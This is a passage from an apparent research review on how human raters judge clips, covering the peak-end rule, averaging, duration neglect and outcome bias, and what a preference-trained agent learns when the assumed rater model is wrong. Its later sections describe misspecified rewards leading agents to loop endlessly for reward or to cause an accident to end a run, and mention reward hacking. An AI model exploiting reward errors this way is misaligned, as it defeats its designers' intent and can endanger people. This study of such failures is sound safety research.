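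Experiments that change the ending don't fully separate the effect of peaks and endings from that of the average, because a milder ending also lowers the average. The extra minutes in the colonoscopy trial slightly reduced average pain. If discomfort in the cold-water experiment stayed at 8.4 for the first minute and then fell evenly by 2.65, the longer trial's average was about 8.0, so people who judge by average discomfort should also have preferred it.

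A better test is whether the peak and the ending improve a prediction that already uses the average. Many researchers haven't run this test, and those who have often had too few participants to detect a small improvement.

### Four weeks of everyday happiness

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, ran this test with 1,889 participants in Germany and Poland. For four weeks, participants received short surveys four or five times a day, and each gave about 70 reports of how happy they felt on a six-point scale. At the end, everyone rated how happy they were in general. Some also either rated how happy they had been over the four weeks or estimated their average report.

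The table shows how much of the variation in people's final ratings the researchers could predict from the average report alone, and how much they could predict after adding each person's happiest and last reports.

| Final question | People | Average alone | With happiest and last reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness in general | 1,889 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happiness over the four weeks | 411 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
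| Average report | 374 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

Only the first improvement was statistically significant. For that question, the average had a weight of 0.52, compared with 0.13 for the happiest report and 0.14 for the last one. For happiness over the four weeks, the last report had a small effect and the happiest had no detectable effect.

Peaks and endings seemed to matter more when Scharbert and colleagues used the happiest and last weeks instead of single reports. Adding these weeks improved the prediction for all three questions. But a week can contain 35 of a person's 140 possible reports, and both weeks correlated at almost 0.9 with the overall average. The researchers warn that part of the improvement may be a statistical artefact.

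The test probably slightly understates how well the peak predicts ratings. The surveys arrived at intervals, so they could easily miss a short, intense moment, while a few missing reports hardly change an average. The peak also varied little from person to person, because the typical person's happiest report was 5.5 out of 6, near the top of the scale.

The comparison is also between people, each of whom gave one final answer to each question. A cheerful person gives high ratings both from day to day and at the end, which strengthens the link between the average and the final rating however people combine moments. A preference model has to predict which of two clips one rater will choose, and differences in cheerfulness between people don't help with that.

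### Bad feelings and good ones

Scharbert and colleagues repeated the analysis for anxiety, stress and energy and found a different pattern. The peak had a clearer effect than the ending for anxiety, and the ending had no effect for stress. They note that earlier researchers also found different peak and end effects for positive and negative feelings. The original film experiment fits this, since the ending added almost nothing for unpleasant films.

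A likely explanation is that people remember bad moments better than good ones. Someone looking back on an anxious month can easily recall its worst day, while the good days of a pleasant month are harder to tell apart, so the most recent one comes to mind first. This explanation fits the energy ratings less well, because people with higher energy peaks gave lower ratings afterwards, once the researchers had controlled for average energy.

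People's later ratings also exaggerated bad feelings more than good ones. Looking back over the four weeks, participants rated their happiness 0.33 standard deviations above the average of their own reports, their anxiety 1.20 above, and their stress 1.13 above. Giving extra weight to the worst moments would produce a difference like this, but the difference could have other causes.

Asking people to estimate their average report reduced the gap to 0.67 for anxiety and 0.46 for stress. The question people are asked therefore affects how well their rating reflects the whole experience, and the same may be true of the question on a rating screen.

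Scharbert and colleagues also compared two definitions of the peak: the person's happiest report, and the report furthest from that person's average in either direction. The happiest report gave better predictions in seven of nine comparisons. People who were asked how happy they had been seem to have searched their memories for happy moments. If a clip contains both a skilful moment and an alarming one, raters asked how safe it was might likewise search for the alarming one. Asking raters only which clip they prefer doesn't tell them which kind of moment to look for.

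The evidence that the peak predicts ratings is stronger for brief danger than the everyday happiness results suggest. The peak affects ratings most clearly when an experience is unpleasant and intense, as a near miss is.

### When the ending stops mattering

Endings matter less outside the laboratory. Miron-Shatz (2009) asked people in three national samples to reconstruct a day episode by episode and then evaluate it. According to *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (2026), the average feeling, with longer episodes counting for more, best predicted the evaluations. People largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks contributed mainly to comparative judgments. Raters who choose between two clips also make a comparative judgment, though a very different one.

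The 2026 paper suggests that intensity explains the difference. The classic experiments used ice water and invasive procedures, while most days are less intense. An ordinary day also ends with going to bed, which is a poor indicator of how the day went.

Studies of holidays disagree about the peak-end rule. Kemp, Burt and Furneaux (2008) found little or no sign of it in people's memories. Geng and colleagues (2013) found peak and end effects, but Scharbert and colleagues advise caution because that study was small and didn't account for the average.

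The delay before rating also seems to matter. *End-of-visit experience* describes research in which peaks and endings predicted ratings soon after an experience but lost their influence between three and seven weeks later. After that, people relied more on what they knew about such events in general. Raters usually judge a clip within seconds, so this fading shouldn't affect them.

#### A chocolate bar and a lollipop

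Do, Rupert and Wolford (2008) reported that children who received a chocolate bar and then bubblegum at Halloween were less satisfied than children who received only the chocolate. The peak-end rule predicts this because the gum makes the ending worse, but the experiment was small.

Mah and Bernstein (2019), in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults*, tried to repeat the result in three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97. In the largest, 560 people received a Mars bar, a lollipop, or both in either order, and rated their satisfaction on a seven-point scale of smiley faces. The Mars bar alone scored 5.7 and the lollipop alone 4.5. These two scores determine what each rule predicts for the pairs.

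| Gifts | If people average | If people use peak and end | If only the best gift counts | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars bar, then lollipop | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| Lollipop, then Mars bar | 5.1 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

The lollipop made no real difference to the ratings, whether it came first or last. Mah and Bernstein conclude that the peak-end rule applies barely or not at all to simple pleasures like these. The results also fit averaging poorly, since averaging predicts that a lollipop should lower the rating in either position. A rating based on the best gift fits both pairs, so the results fit the peak part of the rule better than the ending part.

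The other two experiments were less decisive. Students were more satisfied when they received the sweets after a longer study than before it, but there was no clear peak-end effect at either time. Older children who received a good toy followed by a dull one were somewhat less satisfied than those who received only the good toy (5.5 compared with 6.0), but the difference could be due to chance. Mah and Bernstein also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. For all three experiments together, it favoured no peak-end effect by about 8 to 1.

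But receiving two sweets is an odd test of a rule about memory, because the event lasted a few seconds and people could easily keep both gifts in mind. Nobody ate anything before giving a rating, either. Mah and Bernstein suggest that people may not need a shortcut for something so simple. A two-second clip of a robot might be just as easy to judge as a whole, but a ten-minute run probably isn't.

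#### First impressions

In some tasks, the beginning matters more than the ending. Sinclair, Wang and Adcock (2024), in *First impressions or good endings?*, ran nine studies in which 569 people opened boxes of objects at an imaginary garage sale. Every box had the same total value, but the valuable objects were spread evenly or bunched at the beginning, middle or end.

When Sinclair and colleagues asked soon afterwards, people strongly preferred the boxes that started well, and overestimated their value. After a night's delay, people liked the boxes with a cluster of valuable objects equally, wherever the cluster came. But those who had already given an opinion on the first day still preferred a good start.

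A good ending had no special advantage at either time. The preference for bunched rewards after a delay looks more like a peak effect, since a run of valuable objects stands out in memory. The early preference is more relevant to clips, because raters usually answer straight away. If they behave the same way, they might overrate a car that starts smoothly but later passes too close to a van.

Sörqvist and Marsh (2025) report the opposite bias, in favour of the most recent items, when people judge the environmental friendliness of a sequence, and link it to short-term memory. Neither task involved strong feelings, so neither directly tests the peak-end rule. Together, though, they are evidence against a general tendency to give the end of a sequence extra weight. A designer who assumes a fixed weight for the last frame of every clip would be relying on the least dependable part of the rule.

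### Raters who keep a running score

The snapshot explanation of the peak-end rule assumes that people judge an experience by looking back on it. But people who know they will have to judge it can start forming a verdict during the experience. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, tested whether people judge by looking back or form their verdict along the way.

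Participants saw seven two-digit numbers one at a time, each an amount in an imaginary currency. They then bid for the sequence, recalled as many of the numbers as they could, or did both. In the second experiment, 88 people did both on every trial, so the researchers could compare each bid with the average of all seven numbers and with the average of the numbers the person recalled.

Most people's bids were best explained by all the numbers shown, either alone or together with the ones they remembered. Only a few people seemed to rely on memory alone. Keeping a running average also took effort. In the first experiment, people who knew they might have to bid recalled 50% of the numbers, while people who only had to remember them recalled 61%.

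Averaging looks natural in these results partly because the instructions told participants that each sequence was worth its average. The numbers also didn't alarm participants, whereas a half-second beside a parked van might alarm a rater enough to disrupt their running score.

In *Retrospective Evaluation of Sequential Events and the Influence of Preference-Dependent Working Memory*, Lim, Yoon and colleagues (2020) used pictures instead of numbers. Averaging again described people's ratings better than the peak-end rule, although the peak and the ending still helped predict them. Raters may well keep a rough average but give extra weight to whatever stood out.

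That mixture is easy to write as a preference model:

S(clip) = a × average + b × worst step + c × last step

If b and c are zero, the rater averages. If a is zero, the rater follows the peak-end rule with the worst step as the peak. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. The ten-minute fast run then scores 0.6 × 0.399 + 0.3 × (−1.1) + 0.1 × 0.4, or about −0.05, while slow driving scores 0.35. Even a rater who gives most of the weight to the average would prefer slow driving because of one close pass. That pass makes up less than a thousandth of the average, but it is the worst step, so a modest b is enough to change the verdict.

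This is why a small improvement over the average, like the one Scharbert and colleagues found, can't show how raters treat brief danger. In most experiences, the worst moment is only somewhat worse than the rest, so b barely changes the prediction. Its effect is large only in the rare clips with a short spike, which are the ones that matter for safety.

### Length and the share of bad moments

Duration neglect is the best-supported finding. Alaybek and colleagues found almost no link between an experience's length and its rating, and averaging and the peak-end rule, the two main explanations of such ratings, both predict this. But Ariely found that length mattered for pain that changes in intensity, and *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (2026) notes that length may matter when something draws attention to it. A progress bar under a video might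 draw enough attention to have this effect.

But a rater can neglect the length of an experience and still notice how much of it was bad. Suppose a ten-step clip contains one close pass. If the clip becomes twice as long and contains two, the average stays the same, so a rater who averages ignores the extra length. If the clip stays at ten steps but contains five close passes, the average falls from 0.25 to −0.35, and the same rater notices. A rater who follows the peak-end rule ignores both changes.

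The research supports the first kind of neglect much better than the second. Since an average predicts ratings about as well as the peak and the ending, people may well respond to the share of an experience that was bad. A designer can expect raters to give a long run and a short one similar ratings if both are equally risky throughout. The designer has much less reason to expect similar ratings for a car that passes too close once and one that does so five times in the same few seconds.

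## Whether people watching someone else judge in the same way

Most people in the peak-end studies rated something they had felt themselves. A rater who watches a clip of an agent feels no pain and can often replay the clip, so the rules that describe how patients and filmgoers judge may not apply.

### Numbers and graphs of someone else's discomfort

Some early evidence for the peak-end rule came from onlookers. In Varey and Kahneman's 1992 study, people read lists of numbers rating another person's discomfort and largely ignored how long the discomfort lasted. They had every number in front of them, so forgetting can't explain the neglect. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, suspected that the list format caused it, because guessing the average of a column of numbers is easier than adding it up.

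The researchers gave 113 students 36 records of imaginary people who had sat in a vibrating room, listened to drilling or put up with something similar. Each record gave a discomfort score from 0 to 10 for every five minutes, and the students rated the whole experience from 0 to 100. Some students saw plain lists of numbers. Others saw bar charts in a frame with room for ten bars, or 50 minutes. The rest saw lists with ten slots, some of them empty, to check whether the frame alone drew attention to how long the experience lasted.

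Students who saw bar charts rated 25 minutes as clearly worse than 15, and 35 as clearly worse than 25. Length mattered much less to students who saw lists. Across both kinds of list, the average rating rose only from 45 at 15 minutes to 48 at 35 minutes.

Liersch and McKenzie also worked out which rule best explained each student's ratings.

| Format | Adding | Averaging | Peak and end | None of these |
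|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with empty slots | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Bar chart | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |

Most students averaged the numbers in one list but used the peak and the ending for the other, even though both lists contained the same numbers. The researchers think this difference is probably due to chance. The percentages are rough because each format had fewer than 40 students.

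A second experiment, with 120 students, suggested that the charts had led people to add up the discomfort because they judged how much of the frame the bars filled. In a frame with room for ten bars, discomfort levels of 2, 5 and 8 fill 15 of 100 squares, while 2, 5, 8 and 4 fill 19, so the longer episode looks worse. If the frame ends where the episode ends, the same bars fill 15 of 30 squares (50%) and 19 of 40 (47.5%), so the longer episode looks slightly better. When the researchers shortened the frames like this, students again partly ignored how long the episode lasted.

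A designer who puts a chart of moment-by-moment risk beside each clip may therefore unintentionally determine how raters combine those risks. A chart that always spans ten minutes would encourage raters to add the risks up, while one that stretches to fit the run would encourage them to average.

The study also gives a reason to be careful with older evidence for the peak-end rule, much of which came from group averages. For the plain list, three times as many students used averaging as used the peak-end rule, yet the students' average ratings correlated about equally with both, at 0.87 for averaging and 0.84 for the peak-end rule. When the researchers removed the 19% who used the peak-end rule, the correlations changed to 0.95 and 0.63. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons pools raters in much the same way, so a rule that fits the pooled comparisons reasonably well may describe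 only a few of the raters.

Liersch and McKenzie conclude that the peak-end rule may mainly describe remembered experiences, and that when people don't have to remember the moments, they use all of them. Raters with a replay button are somewhere between these two cases, because they can rewatch any moment but can't see all the moments at once, as they could in a list or chart.

### Half a year of sales

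Job appraisals are closer to ratings of agents, because the rater judges how well someone performed. In *Evaluating Dynamic Performance*, Reb and Cropanzano (2007) had 64 business students play a supervisor and rate imaginary salespeople from −100 to 100 based on 26 weeks of sales figures. Salespeople with the same average could have very different patterns of sales over that period.

| Sales over the 26 weeks | Average rating |
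|---|---|
| Improved steadily | 25 |
| Dipped in the middle | 12 |
| Stayed level | 2 |
| Peaked in the middle | −1 |
| Declined steadily | −17 |

The students had instructions to rate only past performance. They predicted future performance separately, and a bright red heading on the screen showed which of the two they were doing. Average sales mattered most, with ratings rising from −52 for the lowest average to 59 for the highest. But some salespeople whose sales rose over the half-year got ratings as high as colleagues whose sales fell but totaled $46,800 more.

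The students seem to have compared the finish with the start, because the final weeks alone can't explain their ratings. Sales that dipped in the middle finished about as high as sales that improved steadily, yet scored 13 points lower. The same liking for improvement, rather than regret, could explain why raters in the delivery game gave a clip a lower rating if the van began in a good position. If raters of agents share this liking, they may prefer a car that drives dangerously at first and then becomes safer to one that is mildly risky throughout.

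Reb and Cropanzano suggest that the students may have been extrapolating, letting their expectations of future performance affect their ratings of past performance. Assmus and colleagues assume something similar about people who rate clips.

The format mattered here too. Students who saw tables gave the best sellers 70 and the worst −76, while those who saw graphs gave them 48 and −29. Averages may have counted for more in tables because a column full of minus signs is hard to miss. Steady improvement earned 33 in a graph but only 17 in a table.

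The experiment is less informative about brief danger, because it didn't include anyone with one disastrous week in an otherwise ordinary half-year. Reb and Cropanzano suggest studying that case in later research. Work by Lee and Dalal (2011) suggests that an employee's highest and lowest results, as well as the average, can influence a rating.

A good finish doesn't always raise ratings. In *Influence of order effects and mode of judgement on assessments of ability*, Smith, Greenlees and Manley (2009) showed 240 club-level ultimate frisbee players footage of another player, who either began well and got worse or began badly and got better. Those who gave a single rating at the end favoured the player who began well. The frisbee players were rating ability, while the business students were rating results, which may explain the difference. Viewers who have decided that a player is good can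 blame later mistakes on bad luck. Raters who decide early that a car drives well might excuse a close pass in the same way.

### Short faults in a video

Digital television pictures sometimes break up for a moment, and broadcasters want to know how much this spoils a programme. A short fault in an otherwise normal video is similar in structure to a brief danger in an otherwise normal drive.

*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments on such faults. The intensity of the worst fault predicted ratings best, and how long a fault lasted had little effect. Viewers also rated a 30-second video lower if the worst picture came at the end rather than the beginning. These results are the best evidence that something like the peak-end rule applies to people who watch a video and then judge it.

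The effect of the ending disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously as they watched. Asking people who rate agents to move a slider during the clip might therefore stop them from giving the last few seconds too much weight.

Timing also affects how listeners rate speech. *Instantaneous and Overall Judgements for Time-Varying Speech Quality* (2001) reports that listeners took about 10 seconds to react to a large, sudden drop in quality but about 30 seconds to react to an improvement. A late drop also affected the overall rating more than an early one. If people rating agents recover from alarm as slowly, they will still be uneasy when a clip ends ten seconds after a close pass.

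In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder model how viewers combine their impressions of a video into one rating. They had people judge a three-minute video continuously, then give overall ratings to segments of 10 to 180 seconds. Their model takes a non-linear average over the moments, giving less weight to those further from the end.

A common form of non-linear average, though not necessarily theirs, is

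overall badness = (average of badnessᵖ)^(1/p)

If p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p grows, bad moments count for more, and the result approaches the badness of the worst moment. Suppose a close pass has a badness of 1 and every other step has a badness of 0.

| Clip | Ordinary average | p = 3 | Worst moment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, one close pass | 0.10 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Ten steps, five close passes | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |
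| 1,200 steps, one close pass | 0.0008 | 0.09 | 1 |

Raters with a p of 3 would take one close pass in a short clip seriously and still notice if there were five. They would mostly overlook a single close pass in a ten-minute run, though less completely than raters who average.

Unlike a television fault, however, a dangerous moment can look quite different once the viewer knows that nobody got hurt. Anyone can see that a picture has broken up, whatever happens afterwards.

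### When luck changes the verdict

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by how it turned out, even when they know everything the decision maker knew. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain. An operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it kills 8% of patients. His doctor decides to go ahead.

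Twenty students rated this decision and others like it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The instructions asked them to judge the thinking behind the decision. The doctor's decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, students rated the decision with the better outcome higher 44% of the time, the one with the worse outcome higher 9% of the time, and both the same the rest of the time.

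The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have affected their ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, and all four had rated lucky decisions higher on average.

Students might still have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment in which 40 students judged simple gambles. A man can take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated his choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

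If he took the $200, the students rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. So onlookers can respond to outcomes that never happened, as Bewley and Lecue suspected people do when rating agents. But these students read what the gamble would have paid, while a clip of an agent seldom shows what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one version. The decision scored 1.78 if the operation succeeded and 0.68 if it failed. The gap was larger than in the original experiment. One likely reason is that many of the original students remembered their answer to the first version of a case and repeated it for the second. If so, showing raters two clips of the same decision side by side,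 one with a lucky outcome and one with an unlucky outcome, might reduce the bias.

The replication also found outcome bias among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count (1.71 compared with 0.96). These people were unusual, since participants averaged about 4.3 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes) when asked whether the outcome should affect their evaluation. Most raters may therefore see nothing wrong with rewarding an agent for good luck.

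Raters are sometimes right to consider the outcome. Baron and Hershey point out that people who don't know the odds can learn about them from the outcome, and raters of agents rarely know the odds. Suppose a rater watches a car overtake on a blind bend and thinks it equally likely that this manoeuvre causes a crash 1% or 20% of the time. If the car crashes, the rater should now be 95% sure that the higher figure is correct. If it doesn't crash, the rater's confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to 45%.

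A crash is therefore good evidence that the overtaking was reckless, and raters who mark it down may be reasoning well. Raters are not reasoning well if they treat a lucky escape as a sign of good driving, because it is almost no evidence that the overtaking was sensible.

These experiments also help answer whether people forgive a reckless move that ends well, which the delivery game left open. Many onlookers clearly take luck into account, whereas raters who judged purely by regret would ignore it. But nearly half of the pairs in the original experiment were ties, so people don't judge purely by outcomes either.

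### Near misses that pass for successes

An onlooker who judges by outcomes may see little wrong with a near miss, since nothing bad came of it. According to Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, this happens in organisations. Students and NASA staff gave similar ratings to managers whose projects had escaped failure by luck and managers whose projects had succeeded without a near miss. Dillon and Tinsley argue that people count near misses as successes and then feel safer. They distinguish how risky a situation feels from its statistical risk, which a lucky escape doesn't change.

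How risky the driving feels could also change as a rater works. Someone who has watched 20 close passes without a collision may find the next one unremarkable, even though the driving is no safer.

Whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. A 2012 paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin on hazards such as hurricanes found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, according to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015). Someone who sees the same event as a disaster that almost happened has less reason to feel reassured.

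Most people seem to find near misses reassuring. An article on interpreting near misses from AIHA, an association for workplace health and safety professionals, calls the research on this unequivocal. Few raters of agents are safety professionals, who according to the article are almost the only people who routinely treat near misses as warnings before anything has gone wrong.

The peak-end rule works on the rater's reaction to each moment, and a danger that ends well may not produce a strong reaction. The rule can therefore be consistent with the points above, even though it seems to predict that half a second beside a parked van will dominate the rating of a whole clip. In the driving example, if raters who follow the rule score a close pass in the middle of the fast clip at −1.1, they prefer the slow clip 67% of the time. If they see the pass as ordinary fast driving, worth 0.4, the fast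 clip scores 0.4 and the slow clip 0.35, so they prefer the slow clip only 49% of the time. If three raters in ten are alarmed and the other seven are not, the slow clip wins 54% of comparisons. Someone who saw only these answers would think the whole group was nearly indifferent to close passes.

Seeing a near miss may be more alarming than reading about one. People read descriptions of the medical decisions and gambles, while the viewers who reacted most to the worst moment were watching a screen. Watching a car almost clip a van might startle a rater in a way that reading about it wouldn't, and the peak-end rule can make raters sensitive to this kind of visible danger. But if a driver overtakes on a blind bend and the road turns out to be empty, the clip contains no frightening frame. The rater has to infer the danger from the chance that a car could have been coming, and the peak-end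 rule doesn't help with that.

Outcome bias and the peak-end rule both predict a low rating when a clip ends in a crash, because the crash is a bad outcome, the worst moment and a bad ending. Their predictions conflict for lucky escapes, which are far more common than crashes. Even if overtaking on the blind bend caused a crash 20% of the time, about 80 of every 100 clips would show an empty road.

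Researchers could test this with three versions of the same overtaking clip. One would stop while the car is still on the wrong side of the road, another would continue until the road turns out to be empty, and the last would show the car narrowly avoiding an oncoming lorry and then driving on normally. If raters remember the worst moment, they should rate the lorry version lowest. If they treat near misses as successes, they should rate it about as highly as the empty-road version, and might rate both above the clip that stops before the outcome is known.

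## What an agent learns about brief danger when the assumed rule is wrong

The evidence doesn't settle which rule raters use, but every training method has to assume one, and most assume that raters add up rewards. If raters use a different rule, training still appears to work, because the reward model fits many of the comparisons and outputs a reward for every step. The mistake affects only the agent's behaviour, and its effect depends on the rule the raters actually used.

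### Regret mistaken for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when raters judge by regret but the learner assumes that raters add up rewards. Both rules score a clip by summing one number per step, which is the reward under the assumed rule and the optimal advantage (regret with its sign reversed) under the raters' rule. The learner finds whichever numbers explain the raters' choices, so here it learns the optimal advantage. The software then treats these numbers as rewards and trains an agent to maximize their total.

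This looks like a serious mistake, because an advantage already includes an action's later consequences. In the brick-wall example, the car's three steps before the crash each have a reward of 0, but their advantages are 0, −5 and −95.

Exact advantages still preserve the best behaviour. In every state, at least one action has an advantage of zero, and no action has more. The agent's total can therefore never exceed zero, and it stays at zero only if the agent takes a best action at every step. A car that brakes in time totals 0 and a car that drives on totals −100, so the agent learns to brake. The discount factor also stops mattering, because the best future total from every state is zero at any discount.

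The mistake can even speed up learning. The penalty arrives with the decision that made the crash unavoidable, so the agent doesn't have to trace a later crash back to its cause. On 100 small grid tasks, agents trained on advantages learned from 100,000 error-free simulated comparisons needed less experience than agents trained on the true rewards. But anyone who knows that the numbers are advantages can skip this training and have the agent take the highest-valued action in each state.

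The result may also explain why RLHF works so well for chatbots. Developers often treat each reply as a separate task and ignore the turns that follow, which seems wrong for a conversation. But if raters judge by regret, the score for a reply already accounts for the rest of the conversation, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct.

Lin and Brown cite the result as a reason a standard learner can recover the best behaviour from raters who judge by regret, although they themselves use contrastive preference learning.

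However, an advantage applies only to the surroundings in which raters judged it. On a dry road, a car can approach a junction fast and brake late without danger, so the approach has an advantage of zero. On ice, the same approach ends in a crash, but the learned advantage is still zero. A reward that penalised the crash itself would still be correct, and an agent retrained on ice could use it to learn to brake earlier.

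### Loops that pay

Real learners only approximate the advantages, and the guarantee fails if the highest learned advantage in any state isn't exactly zero. As with ordinary rewards, comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine the overall level of the advantages.

In the delivery game, an ordinary move has a reward of −1. A move towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and a move away from it has an advantage of −2, because the van loses 1 for the move and ends up one move further away. Driving one cell forward and one cell back therefore totals −2. If all the learned values are 1.2 too high, the same two moves total 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. An agent that maximises its total can then drive back and forth forever, gaining 0.4 each time, and it avoids the destination because arriving would end the run. An agent that takes the highest-valued action in each cell still drives straight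 to the destination, because 1.2 is more than −0.8.

A loop is a stretch that starts and ends in the same state. If the best loop has a positive total reward, the agent never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent looks for a way to end the run, even in tasks where it should carry on. When only an accident can end the run, reward values that are slightly too low give the agent a reason to cause an accident.

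In 1,080 training runs on 90 small grids, the researchers compared agents that treated the learned values as rewards with agents that took the highest-valued action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were nearly optimal. The mistake is therefore often harmless, but nobody has explained what makes the best loop positive or negative, so a designer can't tell in advance whether an agent will be affected.

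Adding clips that end early, as Knox and colleagues did for raters who add up rewards, reduces the problem. It moves the highest value in each state towards zero, but not all the way. A designer could also subtract each state's highest value, which made the two kinds of agent perform identically on the 90 grids. The researchers advise against this because it could change the best behaviour if raters do add up rewards. They conclude that the mismatch is "not ruinous" on average but often leaves an arbitrary bias towards or away from ending a run. All the comparisons in these tests came from simulated raters who followed regret exactly.

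### How accurate the model of people has to be

Other researchers have studied how much errors in a model of people distort the reward a learner infers. Most of this work concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from people's actions instead of their ratings of clips, so it applies to raters only by analogy.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that have a correct model of a simulated person's irrationality with learners that assume the person is roughly rational. The wrong assumption harmed learning far more than the irrationality did. In one example, a person on a grid looks at most four steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because they can't see another one further away. A learner that assumes they saw both concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one. A rater who judges a clip mainly by its last seconds could similarly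 mislead a learner that assumes they weighed the whole clip. The learner would conclude that the rater had noticed an early danger and didn't mind it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error in the assumed model of human behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. Given any set of demonstrations of any task with continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. This person departs from the assumed model only around the exact actions in the data, so they consider the case unlikely in practice.

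They also prove a more reassuring result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average error in the model of the person

Here c measures how sharply each action narrows down the possible rewards. The error in the model is an average over the situations the person encounters. In tests with simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash, and the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to how they played.

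This reassurance may not extend to brief danger. The proof requires behaviour in every state to depend on every unknown part of the reward. We can't tell from how someone drives on an empty road how much they mind passing close to a van, so a reward with a separate penalty for close passes does not meet that condition. Each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the reward at the goal or the position of the landing pad.

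Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, partly because they measure errors in the reward differently. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers that define two rewards, so a reward of 0.01 for keeping clear of vans is very close to a reward of −0.01, although the two teach opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate count two reward functions as close if they rank possible ways of behaving in nearly the same order.

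By this standard, the usual models of human behaviour offer no useful guarantee if the learner is even slightly wrong about how people discount the future or how the environment responds to their actions. Suppose changing lanes has a reward of 990 and changing back has a reward of −1,000. For a driver who values reward at each step at 99% of the same reward one step earlier, the two moves cancel out, because 990 − 0.99 × 1,000 = 0. These rewards don't affect the driver's behaviour, so a learner can't detect them. At 98%, the same two moves gain 10, so an agent with that discount factor would have a reason to keep changing lanes back and forth for ever.

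Rewards that cancel in this way also leave regret unchanged, so a learner that assumes regret and has the wrong discount factor probably has the same problem. A learner that correctly assumes ratings depend on summed reward would detect these rewards, because they would add 990 to the total for a clip showing only the first lane change.

A wrong assumption about how consistently people follow their preferences does not cause this damage. The negative results also rule out only a guarantee, since they show that some reward functions would badly mislead the learner, but a typical one might not. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which uses a blunter measure of error, describes the practical aim as finding out how much of the mismatch a designer has to remove.

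A learner that assumes raters judge by regret can also be wrong about the agent in the clip. If it mistakes poor driving for bad luck, it learns the wrong odds for that manoeuvre, an error that *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* calls likelihood mismatch. Kim and colleagues note that the error doesn't arise in their work on language models, where chance doesn't affect what follows from the words chosen.

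### Simulated raters with built-in faults

In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built simulated raters, each with one fault. Their "myopic" rater gives the last step of a clip full weight and each earlier step 90% of the weight of the step after it. Clips lasted 50 steps for walking robots and 25 for robot arms. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and a dangerous moment halfway through counts 7% as much as one at the end.

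Other simulated raters picked the wrong clip one time in ten, chose less consistently when the two clips' totals were close, called ties, or skipped pairs in which neither clip was good. The two training methods that Lee and colleagues tested worked fairly well with ties and skipped pairs but often performed poorly when raters could give wrong answers. For a four-legged robot, raters who skipped pairs or called ties were more useful than one who always picked the clip with the higher total.

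However, skipping could be a problem when clips contain danger. A rater may well skip a pair in which both clips show a close pass, and the learner then gets no label for which pass was worse. None of the four tasks in *B-Pref* involves brief danger, and none of its raters judges by regret or the peak-end rule.

Researchers who use simulated raters also have to decide which failure to measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* avoids raters that add up rewards so that its tests show whether a method can repair a faulty reward, not how it copes with an unrealistic model of raters.

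Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested raters whose mistakes depend on what the clips show. For example, some made more mistakes when two clips looked alike. The researchers used a leading training method that discards answers it classifies as wrong, which works best when mistakes are random. Some patterned mistakes made its agents perform much worse, and methods without such a filter did better in most settings. But for one walking robot, mistakes linked to the force in its joints were easier to filter out than random ones.

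If a learner assumes that raters add up rewards over a whole trajectory, a peak-end rater's answers would look like systematic mistakes. Suppose a rater rejects a long, fast drive because of one close pass. If that answer is very unlikely under the summed rewards, a filter may discard it, along with the evidence that the rater cared about the danger.

### Learners that overweight peaks themselves

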